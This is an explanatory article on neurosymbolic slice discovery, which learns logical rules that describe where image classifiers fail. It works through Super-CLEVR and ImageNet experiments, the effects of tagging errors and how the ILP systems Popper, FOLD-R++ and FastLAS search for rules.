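# Neurosymbolic slice discovery: learning logical rules for a classifier's failures and using them to repair it

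## Background: slices, systematic errors and logical rules

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of several fixed classes, such as "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung" for chest X-rays. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A classifier can do well on average and still fail regularly on one kind of input. A *slice* is a group of inputs that share describable attributes, such as images of utility bikes facing north. An *error slice* is a slice on which the classifier does markedly worse than elsewhere, and slice discovery is the search for error slices. Neurosymbolic slice discovery describes each input in logical facts, learns rules that separate the classifier's failures from its successes, and uses those rules to repair the classifier.

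### How an average hides a group of failures

Developers usually split their labelled data into three parts. The network learns from the training set. The validation set helps them make choices along the way, such as when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end, so that the final score comes from inputs that had no influence on the result. That score is normally an average over the whole set. If a slice makes up a share p of the data, then

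overall accuracy = p × (accuracy inside the slice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy outside it)

If a classifier is 50% accurate on a slice containing 1% of the data and 99% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 98.5%. That figure alone would not reveal that the classifier is wrong on half of the slice.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They score it by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts more probability on the wrong answer. The average loss was 0.35 over all 30,000 people but 0.56 for the 400 or so with a doctorate, which is not very far from the 0.693 that the model would get by giving everyone even odds.

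Accuracy also combines different kinds of mistakes into one number. For a single class, *recall* is the share of its true members that the classifier labels correctly, TP / (TP + FN), and *precision* is the share of inputs with that label that belong to the class, TP / (TP + FP). Here TP is the number of true positives (members with the right label), FN the number of false negatives (members with some other label) and FP the number of false positives (non-members with this label). One mistake can lower both measures for different classes. For example, labeling an urban bicycle "sports bicycle" lowers the recall of "urban bicycle" and the precision of "sports bicycle".

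The best-known examples come from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that finds hip fractures with a recall of 98.1% overall, but 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures among the 643 cases. It also examines a network for collapsed lungs, measured by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a visible chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the network did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which raised the overall AUC.

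A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through the network's errors, and then had to label the drains by hand. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), current standard practice is to compare groups by recorded metadata such as age and sex. That comparison would have missed the problem because it works only for recorded attributes.

### The formal definition

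Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper that also introduced a slice discovery method for images, state what "markedly worse" means. Let X be an input, Y its true label and h the classifier, so that h(X) is the prediction. Let S be 1 if the input belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. Let ℓ be a score that is higher for better predictions, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

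E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1 ] < E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0 ] − ε

E stands for the expected value, and the bar means "given that". The formula means that the expected score inside the slice is lower than the expected score outside it by more than a margin ε, which depends on the application. In their experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy as the score and set ε to ten percentage points.

Eyuboglu and colleagues require a slice to satisfy the inequality and also to be coherent, meaning that it matches a concept a person would recognise. Without the second requirement, the set of all the classifier's mistakes would qualify because accuracy on it is zero, but it would not help predict whether the classifier will fail on a new input. Logical rules are one way to make slices coherent, since a rule must specify the attributes its inputs share.

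The formula compares the slice with everything else, so a slice can look bad merely because it belongs to a difficult class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) instead compares inputs of the same class with and without the attribute. For the collapsed lungs, that means comparing those with drains to those without.

A slice discovery method receives a trained classifier and labelled data, and returns functions that output 1 for inputs they place in a slice and 0 for the rest. Eyuboglu and colleagues count the method as successful if, for every true error slice, at least one of these functions selects members of the slice with precision above some threshold. They set no threshold for recall, so a function that selects only north-facing utility bikes would count as discovering the slice "utility bikes".

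According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, a classifier can fail on a slice because the slice is rare, because the classifier has learned to rely on a correlated feature (the chest drain), or because many of the slice's labels are wrong. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of low-performing group, and the difference matters for repair. Some groups are scarce in the training data, so training for the best average performance neglects them. Knowing which inputs belong to such a group is enough to close that gap. Other groups are hard because they resemble members of another class, which limits how far any model can reduce its error on them.

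### The running example: utility bikes in Super-CLEVR

*Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a set of computer-rendered scenes for testing programs that answer questions about pictures. The scenes contain 21 types of vehicle, from airliners to tandem bikes, in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, and the generator places each vehicle at a random position and orientation. Because a program draws every scene, each one comes with a complete and correct record of its contents.

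In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera (2025) at the Technische Universität Wien used this generator to produce a failure on purpose. They described each vehicle by its type, colour, material, size and one of eight compass directions, which gives 5,376 possible descriptions of a single vehicle. On 10,000 of these scenes they trained the object detector YOLOv5, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and assigns the object a class. One version of the experiment had nine classes, including "urban bicycle", for utility and tandem bikes, and "sports bicycle", for mountain and road bikes. Utility bikes look much like mountain bikes, and the group limited utility bikes to 0.05% of all vehicles in the training set. With three to six vehicles per scene, that is roughly 20 utility bikes, compared with more than 2,000 of each common type.

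The detector then labelled many utility bikes "sports bicycle". Recall was 80% for "urban bicycle" and 100% for "sports bicycle" and three other classes. Mean average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all classes, barely reflected the problem and stayed close to its maximum of 1.0. The 80% is also an average that overstates recall for utility bikes. The validation scenes contained all 21 types in equal proportion, so about half of the urban bicycles were tandem bikes. If the detector got nearly all of those right, it missed around two in five utility bikes.

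Scarcity alone did not cause this. The group trained other detectors on the same images with coarser labels, and when the only classes were "air vehicle" and "land vehicle", recall was 100% for both. The utility bikes were just as scarce, but they were now in the same class as the mountain bikes. Collevati and colleagues use the term *rare slice* for a slice that is infrequent in the data and on which the model performs badly.

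The group planted the failure in this example, so they knew the right answer in advance. That makes the example a fair test of whether a method can find a slice, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody planned. They also learned the rules from the same validation scenes they later used to measure the repaired detector, so the repair results do not come from a held-out test set.

### How to read a logical rule

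One of the rules that the group selected for the "urban bicycle" class is this:

`hard(V0) :- contains(V0,V1), utility_bike(V1), north(V1).`

The rule means that a scene is hard for the detector if it contains a utility bike that faces north. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains the notation. Each piece such as `north(V1)` is an atom, made of a predicate (`north`) and the things it applies to. The sign `:-` means "if". The *head*, to its left, is the conclusion, and the *body*, to its right, holds the conditions. A comma means "and", so all the conditions must hold together, and their order doesn't affect the meaning.

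V0 and V1 are variables, and V0 stands for any scene. V1 appears only in the body, so the body holds if at least one object in the scene meets its conditions. Suppose the description of scene s7 contains the facts `contains(s7,o2)`, `utility_bike(o2)` and `north(o2)`. Substituting s7 for V0 and o2 for V1 satisfies the body, so `hard(s7)` follows. If several rules have this head, a scene is hard when at least one of their bodies holds.

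The body of a rule may also contain "not". One rule that Collevati and colleagues report covers purple utility bikes that are not large and face neither east nor southeast, and its body includes the condition `not size(V1,large)`. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) explains that a negated condition in a logic program is true whenever the attempt to prove the statement fails. Learning systems of this kind usually treat anything absent from the facts as false. If the description of a large bike omits its size, `not size(V1,large)` is therefore true and the rule can apply by mistake. This error does not occur in Super-CLEVR, where the record is complete, but it can occur with photographs, because their descriptions have gaps.

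Taken literally, a rule of this sort classifies every scene with a north-facing utility bike as hard. The detector gets some of those scenes right, so people treat the rule as an approximate description of where failures concentrate.

### Neural, symbolic, neurosymbolic

A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which have no individual meanings that a person could look up. Symbolic AI uses discrete symbols and explicit rules, like the one above, that people can read and programs can reason with. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two, though researchers disagree about how closely they must be combined. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that authors often misapply the term, and reserve it for neural networks joined to symbolic components such as solvers or logical rules. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining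 neurosymbolic AI*, note that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and propose one. Under their definition, a system uses logic to select the possible states of affairs that satisfy a formula, weights each one with a "belief function" (often a neural network), and adds up the weighted results.

Neurosymbolic slice discovery is at the loosely integrated end of this range, because the network classifies and a separate program then learns rules from its correct and incorrect predictions. The Vienna system fits the definition of Delvecchio and colleagues well. It fits that of De Smet and De Raedt less well, because its facts are either true or false, so the weighting has little effect.

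### Where the work comes from

The oldest line of work searches tables for combinations of attribute values with high error, as Chung and colleagues did in a 2018 preprint and a 2019 conference paper. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) learned rules over the features of simulated street scenes and used them to generate more scenes of the same kind. In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues applied slice discovery to images without recorded attributes. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) began a line of work on rules that flag a prediction as probably wrong and then replace it. In 2024, the Vienna group brought inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples and background facts, to slice discovery.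 They sketched the idea in a short symposium paper, and Collevati, Eiter and Higuera Ruiz (2024) then presented experiments at a conference. Research on slice discovery without ILP has continued. *CB-SLICE* (2026) distinguishes slices where a model misidentifies a concept in the image from slices where it identifies every concept correctly but the combination is rare.

### The loop in five steps

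These lines of work differ in their tools, but most of them cover some part of the following loop.

1. **Train and test.** Developers train the classifier, run it on labelled data that it has not seen, and sort the inputs into failures and successes.
2. **Describe the inputs as facts.** Each image becomes a list of its objects and their attributes. In Super-CLEVR the generator supplies the list; for photographs, another model or a person has to write it.
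3. **Learn rules.** An ILP system looks for rules that cover many failures and few successes. The failures count as the *positive* examples, because failure is what the rules must describe.
4. **Check the rules.** A rule may reflect chance or a quirk of the descriptions. Two basic figures are its coverage (the share of inputs that meet its conditions) and its error rate (the share of those inputs that the classifier gets wrong).
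5. **Repair.** Developers collect or generate training data that match the rules and retrain the classifier, or they leave the classifier alone and use rules to correct its outputs. Then they test again, and go round once more if a class is still weak.

Mistakes in an early step carry through to the later ones. If the facts in step 2 leave out the direction a vehicle faces, no ILP system can learn that the classifier fails on bikes facing north, and the new training images in step 5 will show bikes facing in all directions.

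## Describing each input in logical facts

The choice of facts limits every later step, because a rule can contain only conditions that the facts make it possible to check.

### One image as a list of facts

The usual starting point is a *scene graph*, a structured description of an image that lists its objects, their attributes and relations such as "behind" or "next to". Collevati and colleagues give each object, attribute and relation its own node in the graph. Turning the graph into logic is then mechanical, since each connection becomes a fact. This is the first vehicle in one of their Super-CLEVR scenes:

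```
contains(s19,o0).
shape(o0,utility_bike).
color(o0,yellow).
direction(o0,south).
material(o0,metal).
size(o0,large).
```

In words, scene 19 contains a large yellow metal utility bike that faces south. The list describes the other vehicles in the scene in the same way. Some of the group's rules use the shorter form `utility_bike(o0)`, which means the same as `shape(o0,utility_bike)`.

The facts distinguish 21 types of vehicle, while the detector had at most nine classes, so a rule can pick out utility bikes within the class "urban bicycle". But the facts do not record which vehicle the detector mislabelled. A scene counts as a failure for "urban bicycle" if the detector mislabelled at least one urban bicycle in it, so a failing scene may also contain a tandem bike that the detector labelled correctly. The learner has to infer from many scenes what the mislabelled vehicles have in common.

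Even with a complete record of each input, someone has to choose which properties to include as facts. The Super-CLEVR generator also varies the vehicles' texture and records their spatial relations, but the group's facts include neither. The rules therefore cannot describe a slice such as "a bicycle next to a car", which the group lists as a limitation.

### Where the facts can come from

An image generator gives the most reliable facts because it records what it draws, and collecting them takes no extra work. The Vienna group had this advantage with Super-CLEVR, as did Kim and colleagues with their simulated street scenes. Rendered images are also useful for testing the learning step, because wrong facts cannot be the reason for bad rules.

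For real images, metadata is the easiest source of facts. A hospital already stores each patient's age and sex, and every entry can become a fact. This information usually doesn't come from the image, so an unclear X-ray does not make the recorded age wrong. But records serve other purposes, so they may omit the cause of a failure, as they did with the chest drains.

Scene-graph models are networks that list the objects, attributes and relations in an image. They supply relations, which metadata rarely contains, but can use only the names in their training data. A model trained on everyday photographs may have a name for "bicycle" but not for "tandem".

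A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, is more flexible because developers can ask it about any attribute they can put into words, without training a new network. However, its output can omit things that are in the image or include things that are not.

Finally, some classifiers predict named concepts first and derive the class from them, and CB-SLICE uses those concepts to describe slices. The concepts are closely connected to the classifier's decision, since a wrong concept can lead directly to a wrong class. But the classifier predicts them itself, so an image that confuses it is likely to get wrong facts as well.

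### GPT-4.1 and the ImageNet photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each with one label for its main object and no list of attributes. For their second experiment, Collevati and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, write a scene graph for each image, and then corrected the results by hand. They recorded these attributes:

- **Surroundings:** the number of persons, the background (such as "rural outdoor"), whether there is snow, and the time of day.
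- **Vehicle:** its type, colour, orientation (such as "side view"), position (such as "foreground") and visibility (such as "fully visible").

The group gives no figure for how often GPT-4.1 was wrong at this step. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method works on corrected descriptions, but it provides little evidence about uncorrected ones. It is also only a mild test of the attributes, because the four rules that the group selected in the first round use the vehicle's type and none of the other eight attributes. ImageNet's labels already supply the type.

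One of the journal's reviewers objected that the method needs complete scene graphs, which contain labels that its much simpler task does not require. Collevati and colleagues agreed that the method relies on this extra information, and said this was fundamental to the approach because the ILP systems need the attributes to describe a slice. They added that GPT-4.1 could write the scene graphs if none existed.

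That answer still leaves the questions of how much work the descriptions take and how accurate they are. They take less work than describing a whole training set, because the learner needs facts only for the validation images (2,200 in the ImageNet experiment). The work increases if a rule mentions something like snow, because developers then have to find new training images with snow in them, and a person or program must tag the images they search through.

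Another reviewer doubted that the method would extend to medical images such as radiographs. The group replied that scene graphs can in principle be built for any kind of image, conceded that medical images may be harder, and removed a chest X-ray example from their introduction.

### Letting a model choose the vocabulary

The Vienna group settled on a list of attributes for each dataset. Some recent systems ask a vision-language model to propose the list. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, start from a small set of positive images and a small set of negative ones and search for a rule that separates them. They did not apply this to a classifier's failures, but failures and successes would form two such sets. The method has three steps:

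1. A vision-language model looks at the images and proposes a short list of objects, properties and actions, with at most ten of each.
2. For each image, the model reports which of these are present. A birthday photograph might become `[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]`.
3. A conventional search program tries combinations of conditions and keeps the one that classifies the most images correctly. Ties go to the rule whose symbols have the higher weights.

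The weight of a symbol is

w = (n₊ / N₊) × n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative images that contain the symbol, and N₊ is the total number of positive images. A symbol that appears in all six positive images and one negative image has a weight of 6/7, or about 0.86.

Wüst and colleagues tested five open models and scored them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the accuracy on positive images and the accuracy on negative images, so guessing gives 50%. On CLEVR-Hans3, a set of rendered scenes with rules about shape, size, colour and material, the models scored 46–50% when asked for the rule directly and 66–86% with the search. On COCOLogic, which uses photographs and logical rules about everyday objects, three models improved with the search and two got worse.

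The improvement seems to come from the search, not from having the images in written form. The 2025 preprint *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* reports a test in its supplement in which models were given the same written descriptions and asked to find the rule themselves. One model averaged 57.4% with images alone, 56.6% with the descriptions and 70.9% with the search. This supports having a network describe the images and a separate program learn the rules, as neurosymbolic slice discovery does.

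The search cannot use a symbol that the first step missed. The group had GPT-4o judge how often the proposed lists contained what the true rule required. The rate was lowest on Bongard-RWR, a set of photographs illustrating abstract ideas such as "triangular objects", and accuracy there was only 49–58%. The wording of the request also affects which symbols are listed. When asking for objects, the group told the model to avoid "minor details like shadows or textures". If a classifier failed wherever a shadow fell across a vehicle, a list made with that instruction might well omit shadows.

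*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines a different problem, that a model may propose symbols nobody could see in an image. It compares its system with Symbol-LLM, an earlier system in which a language model proposes symbols from the class name alone. For basophils, white blood cells involved in allergic reactions, Symbol-LLM proposed "presence of allergic response", which a picture of a single cell cannot show. In Concept-RuleNet, a vision-language model first lists what is visible in a sample of training images, and a language model then combines symbols into rules of at most three conditions. At test time, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each symbol is present. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its symbols, and a class's score is that of its highest-scoring rule.

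According to Sinha and colleagues, this reduced hallucinated symbols in rules by up to 50% and raised accuracy by about 5% on average over earlier neurosymbolic systems. On two sets of satellite images, the symbols from Symbol-LLM had an average probability below 0.5 of being present. A vision-language model also made these measurements, so they include its mistakes. For example, it scored "high demand for housing" as probably present in satellite images of dense housing. An extended version of the system had the best accuracy on blood cells, but this was only about 21%, which supports the reviewer's doubts about medical images.

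Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of Concept-Level Rules in Visual Scenes*, also have a model propose concepts and their possible values, then select a small set that best accounts for the images. A short list makes rules easier to learn and read, but it might leave out a rare cause of failure.

### How accurate the tags are

Some errors are only in the format. Wüst and colleagues report that Kimi-VL produced malformed lists in about 13% of cases on COCOLogic, typically because it kept repeating items and never closed the list. A program repaired these lists, but the repaired lists were less informative and sometimes contained objects that were not in the image. InternVL3-14B made almost no such errors.

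Omissions are harder to notice. If a large object's size is missing, `size(V1,large)` wrongly fails and `not size(V1,large)` wrongly holds. On CLEVR-Hans3, an InternVL3 model proposed "small" and "large" as properties but often left them out when describing individual objects. With an added function that queried the model directly for an object's size relative to the others, accuracy rose to 96% for InternVL3-14B, from 73% in the main experiment. Asking about one attribute at a time is therefore safer than asking for a full description, though it takes many more requests.

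Many of the Vienna rules include direction, so it deserves particular attention. Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, tested 24 vision-language models on 33,656 multiple-choice questions about how objects are oriented. The best results were 54.2% on coarse questions, such as whether a car faces toward the camera or away from it, and 45.0% on questions about exact angles. These averages include difficult tasks such as imagining an object after several rotations, so models probably do better at stating which way one vehicle faces. But the questions marked the object with a box, which would help in a crowded scene. Newer models may well be more accurate, but anyone who wants rules about direction should first measure how accurately their model identifies it.

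A model may encode an object's orientation even when it answers questions about it wrongly. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, studied four open models that answer questions about rotation badly. They fitted a linear regression to predict the angle from the output of each model's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers. The average error was below about 3°. However, they trained and tested each regression on different rotations of the same picture, and most of the rotations were like turning a photograph on a table. It is still unknown whether one regression would work for new vehicles turning in three dimensions. If it did, developers could get direction tags from the encoder without asking the model in words.

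### What random tagging errors do to a rule

Suppose that a validation set has 400 images and that 40 of them belong to the true slice. The classifier fails on 80% of those (32 images) and on 5% of the other 360 (18 images). Now suppose that the tag for the slice is wrong for 10% of the images in each group, regardless of whether the classifier fails on them. The expected numbers are:

| | Images with the tag | Failures among them |
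|---|---|---|
| True members of the slice | 36 | 28.8 |
| Other images, tagged by mistake | 36 | 1.8 |
| Total | 72 | 30.6 |

The error rate of the tagged slice is 30.6 / 72, or 42.5%, instead of 80%. Most of the drop comes from the 36 images tagged by mistake, and little comes from the four missed members. There are that many mistaken tags because the group outside the slice is nine times as large as the slice.

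The slice is still visible, since the error rate among tagged images, 42.5%, is well above the overall rate of 12.5%, and the tag still covers 30.6 of the 50 failures. But the tag now covers more successes than failures, so a learner that rejects such rules would miss the slice. Repair also becomes less efficient, because if developers use the same tags to select new training images from a similar collection, about half will not belong to the slice.

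Tagging errors obscure rarer slices more. If only 4 of the 400 images truly belonged to the slice and the rates stayed the same, the tagged slice would have an error rate of about 11%, compared with nearly 6% overall. A validation set in which every type is equally common, like the Vienna group's, reduces this problem. Tagging errors also affect longer rules more, because every tag has to be right. If the tags for "utility bike" and "north" are each correct for 90% of the images they should apply to, and their errors are independent, a rule that requires both covers only 81% of its true members.

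### Tagging errors that coincide with the classifier's errors

The calculation assumed that the tagger's mistakes were independent of the classifier's. But both are often neural networks trained on similar photographs, so they may make mistakes on the same images.

Suppose the 40 images in the example show utility bikes, and the tagger calls 24 of the 32 failing ones "mountain bike" while tagging the 8 successes correctly. Only 16 images are now tagged "utility bike", and 8 of them are failures. Suppose also that the other 360 images include 40 real mountain bikes, of which the classifier gets 2 wrong. The tag "mountain bike" then covers 64 images and 26 failures. A learner that tries to cover as many failures as possible would choose this tag, although the classifier gets 95% of the real mountain bikes right. Developers who followed that rule would add more mountain bikes to the training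 set, which could make the classifier even more likely to mistake a utility bike for one.

Overall tag accuracy would not reveal this. Only 24 of the 400 images (6%) have a wrong tag, compared with 10% in the random case. Tag accuracy therefore has to be measured separately for the classifier's failures and successes. People who correct the tags should not know which images the classifier got wrong, because they might look harder for something unusual in those images.

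### Causes that are missing from the vocabulary

When the facts don't include the real cause of the failures, the learner can find a rule that uses an attribute that tends to occur with that cause. Suppose a classifier fails on 80% of 40 blurred photographs and on 5% of 360 sharp ones, and the facts don't include blur. If 30 of the blurred photographs and 60 of the sharp ones show night scenes, the rule "fails at night" covers 90 images. The classifier fails on 27 of them, an error rate of 30%, compared with about 7% for the daytime images. Night scenes would meet the definition of an error slice with a margin of ten percentage points, even though sharp night photographs are no harder to classify than sharp daytime ones.

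More data from the same source would confirm the rule, because blur and darkness would still occur together. The developers would discover the mistake only by comparing sharp and blurred night photographs. If they collected sharp night photographs and retrained on them, they would add no examples of blur, the real problem.

The search can make a similar mistake when the right word is available but there are few images. The supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* describes a CLEVR-Hans3 task whose true rule was "small metal cube and small metal sphere". The search with Qwen3-VL instead found a rule about red objects and gold cylinders that fitted all but one of the 20 images. When Wüst and colleagues removed "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary, accuracy rose by 13.3%. In another task, the concept was carrying a surfboard. The search returned "holding" with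 20 photographs and included the surfboard with 100. More images helped there because "surfboard" was in the vocabulary.

Even "north" in the Vienna rules may be a substitute for how much of a vehicle's side is visible. Collevati and colleagues made utility bikes rare without singling out any direction, so their rarity does not explain why north and south stand out. With only about 20 utility bikes in the training set, chance may have left very few facing north. But the rules that the group selected for dirt bikes and articulated buses also specify north, which suggests a shared cause. If vehicles facing north or south appear end-on to the camera, much of their shape is out of view, so similar types are harder to tell apart. The group's vocabulary has no fact for how much of the side is visible, so a rule could express this only through the direction.

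## Learning rules that separate failures from successes

Once each image has a list of facts, a program can search for rules whose conditions hold for many of the classifier's failures and few of its successes. Collevati and colleagues used the ILP systems Popper, FOLD-R++ and FastLAS for this. All three accept rules that make some mistakes, but they weigh the mistakes differently, so they can return different rules from the same data.

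### The learning problem

An ILP system receives background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. Its task is to find a hypothesis h, which is a set of rules, such that

B ∪ h ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ h ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

Here ∪ combines two sets, ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". Together, the facts and the rules must entail every positive example and no negative example. In slice discovery, each example is a statement such as `hard(s19)`.

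The learner uses the classifier's failures as positive examples. If it used the successes instead, the rules would describe most of the data and reveal little about what goes wrong. Collevati and colleagues credit this inversion to *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017), which introduced the predecessor of FOLD-R++. They run the learner separately for each class on which the classifier does badly, so the rules for "urban bicycle" come only from failures and successes on urban bicycles.

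In slice discovery each image comes with its own facts, whereas textbook ILP problems have a single set of background facts, such as one family tree, shared by all examples. The FastLAS files number the vehicles in every scene from 0, so `color(0,yellow)` in scene 19 and `color(0,gray)` in scene 32 describe different vehicles. A system that pooled these facts would treat the two vehicles as one that is both yellow and gray. FastLAS avoids this by storing each image's facts inside its own example. Popper keeps all the facts in one file but uses a unique name for every vehicle, such as `o0_19`, and FOLD-R++ reads a table with one row per image.

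### Why a perfect hypothesis is undesirable

Take a class with 100 images, of which the classifier gets 20 wrong, and these candidate rules:

| Conditions | Failures covered | Successes covered |
|---|---|---|
| utility bike | 19 | 31 |
| utility bike, north | 10 | 2 |
| utility bike, south | 8 | 3 |
| utility bike, north, yellow, rubber | 2 | 0 |

None of these rules meets the formal definition. The first covers nearly all the failures but also 31 successes, while the last covers no successes but misses 18 failures. A learner required to find a perfect hypothesis would have to keep adding narrow rules like the last one until they covered all 20 failures. At the extreme, it could write one rule for each failing image that lists everything in the image. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, point out that an ILP system can trivially construct rules this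 specific. Such rules would correctly separate failures from successes in the validation set but would match almost no new images.

ILP researchers call data *noisy* if no sensible hypothesis fits all of it, often because some labels are wrong. In slice discovery, the data can be noisy even when every label is correct, because the facts don't fully determine whether the classifier will fail. The classifier may get two north-facing utility bikes right because of lighting or a clear background that the facts don't include. The learner therefore has to accept some mistakes to keep its rules short or few in number.

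### Which object is to blame

Because each Super-CLEVR example is a whole scene, the learner has to identify which vehicle caused a failure. A rule can describe a vehicle by one or more of its five attributes, which gives 31 possible descriptions per vehicle. A failing scene with five vehicles can therefore match up to 155 different single-vehicle descriptions. If the detector mislabelled only one vehicle, at most 31 of those descriptions apply to it.

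The learner can find the right vehicle only by comparing many scenes. Sedans appear in failing scenes but also in many successful ones, so the rule "contains a sedan" covers too many successes. Utility bikes are more concentrated in the failing scenes. The comparison is less reliable when there are few failing scenes, because a vehicle unrelated to the failures may appear in several of them by chance.

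One rule that Popper returned for "urban bicycle" may be an example of this. It covers scenes with a utility bike facing southeast and a small metal vehicle. The rule uses a separate variable for each, but both variables can stand for the same vehicle, so a single small metal utility bike facing southeast meets all the conditions. A second vehicle could matter, for instance by blocking the view of the bike, but the rule has no condition about position. It may fit a coincidence in the validation scenes.

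Developers could avoid the problem by using each vehicle as an example instead of each scene, with rule heads such as `hard(V1)`, where `V1` is a vehicle. The correct labels and boxes would show which vehicles the detector got wrong. The facts would have to link each vehicle to its surroundings. Otherwise, the learner could not find causes outside the vehicle.

### Mode bias: which rules the learner may consider

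The number of possible rules is enormous even with a small vocabulary. Cropper and Morel give an upper bound on the number of rules:

H × vᵃ × Σ C(P × vᵃ, i), summed over i from 1 to m

*H* is the number of predicates allowed in the head, and *P* is the number allowed in the body. A rule may have up to *v* variables and *m* conditions, and a predicate takes at most *a* arguments. *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The Vienna group's Popper files have 42 body predicates: `contains`, and one for each vehicle type, colour, direction, size and material. With two variables and up to four conditions, the bound is about 131 million rules.

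Most of these make no sense, such as a rule in which a scene faces north. A *mode bias* excludes them. It is a set of declarations that specify which predicates may appear in a rule's head or body and what each applies to. In Popper, `head_pred(hard,1)` allows `hard` in the head with one argument, and `body_pred(north,1)` allows `north` in the body. Further declarations specify that `hard` applies to scenes and `north` to vehicles. If V0 must be a scene and V1 a vehicle in it, only about 11,500 rules with up to four conditions remain. But a hypothesis may contain several rules, and these 11,500 form about 66 million pairs.

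FOLD-R++ has no mode bias. Its rules can use any column in the table, so developers restrict the search by choosing the columns.

Negation makes the search larger but allows shorter descriptions. Without it, a rule can require one of the eight directions or leave direction open, which gives nine options. With negation, a rule can exclude several directions and so allow any non-empty set of them, which gives 255. Popper's rules contain no negation, so Popper would need six rules to cover purple utility bikes that are not large and face neither east nor southeast, one for each remaining direction, whereas FastLAS needs one. Collevati and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Popper was faster than the other two but found fewer of the slices.

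The choice of declarations therefore also limits what the learner can discover. The group let FastLAS negate size, direction and material, but not vehicle type or colour, so it could not return "a utility bike of any colour except yellow" as a single rule, even if that was the true pattern.

### Popper: discarding hypotheses in groups

Popper repeats three steps, which Cropper and Morel call generate, test and constrain. It generates a hypothesis that satisfies the declarations, tests it on all the examples and, if the hypothesis fails, adds constraints that exclude related ones. It generates hypotheses using answer set programming (ASP), in which a solver finds the combinations of statements that satisfy a set of rules and constraints. It tests them using Prolog, an older logic programming language that can also handle lists and numbers.

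The constraints depend on how the hypothesis failed. Suppose Popper is looking for a perfect hypothesis and tests "utility bike" on the example above. This rule covers 31 successes, so it is too general. Any more general hypothesis would cover the same 31 successes, so Popper can discard every such hypothesis without testing it, including any that keeps this rule and adds others. The rule "utility bike, north" misses 10 failures, so it is too specific. Adding conditions cannot make it cover those failures, so Popper can discard every more specific version.

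Popper compares the form of two hypotheses to decide whether one is more general than the other. One rule *subsumes* another if, after a suitable substitution for its variables, everything in it also appears in the other. For example, the rule with the conditions `contains(V0,V1), utility_bike(V1)` subsumes the one that adds `north(V1)`. One hypothesis is more general than another if each rule in the second is subsumed by some rule in the first. This comparison misses some logical consequences, but a program can always finish it, whereas no program can decide in every case whether one rule entails another.

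Popper tries hypotheses from smallest to largest, measured by the number of literals (each rule's head and each of its conditions count as one literal). The first perfect hypothesis it finds is therefore the smallest. According to *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021), another reason for this order is that small hypotheses exclude more alternatives when they fail. Popper also skips redundant hypotheses in which one rule subsumes another (*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, 2022).

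The original Popper could not handle noise. *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can. It first looks for small sets of rules that each cover some positive examples, then combines them into a larger hypothesis. It chooses the combination by *minimal description length*, which balances the size of a hypothesis against the number of examples it gets wrong. The Vienna group ran Popper in this noisy mode.

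A simple cost of this kind adds the number of literals to the number of mistakes. In the example, having no rule misses 20 failures, for a cost of 20. "Utility bike" has three literals (`hard`, `contains` and `utility_bike`), misses one failure and covers 31 successes, for a cost of 35. The cost of "Utility bike, north" is 4 + 10 + 2 = 16. Adding the rule for south brings the cost to 8 + 2 + 5 = 15, so the pair has the lowest cost by one point.

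The learner can still discard hypotheses in groups under this cost function. The rule for yellow rubber bikes facing north misses 18 failures, so every more specific version also misses at least 18 and has a cost above 18. Once the learner has found a hypothesis with a cost of 16, it can ignore all of these versions.

This cost makes small slices hard to find. A rule with four literals lowers the cost only if it covers at least five more failures than successes. If the validation set contains only four failures from a slice, the learner will not add such a rule for the slice, even if the classifier fails on every member.

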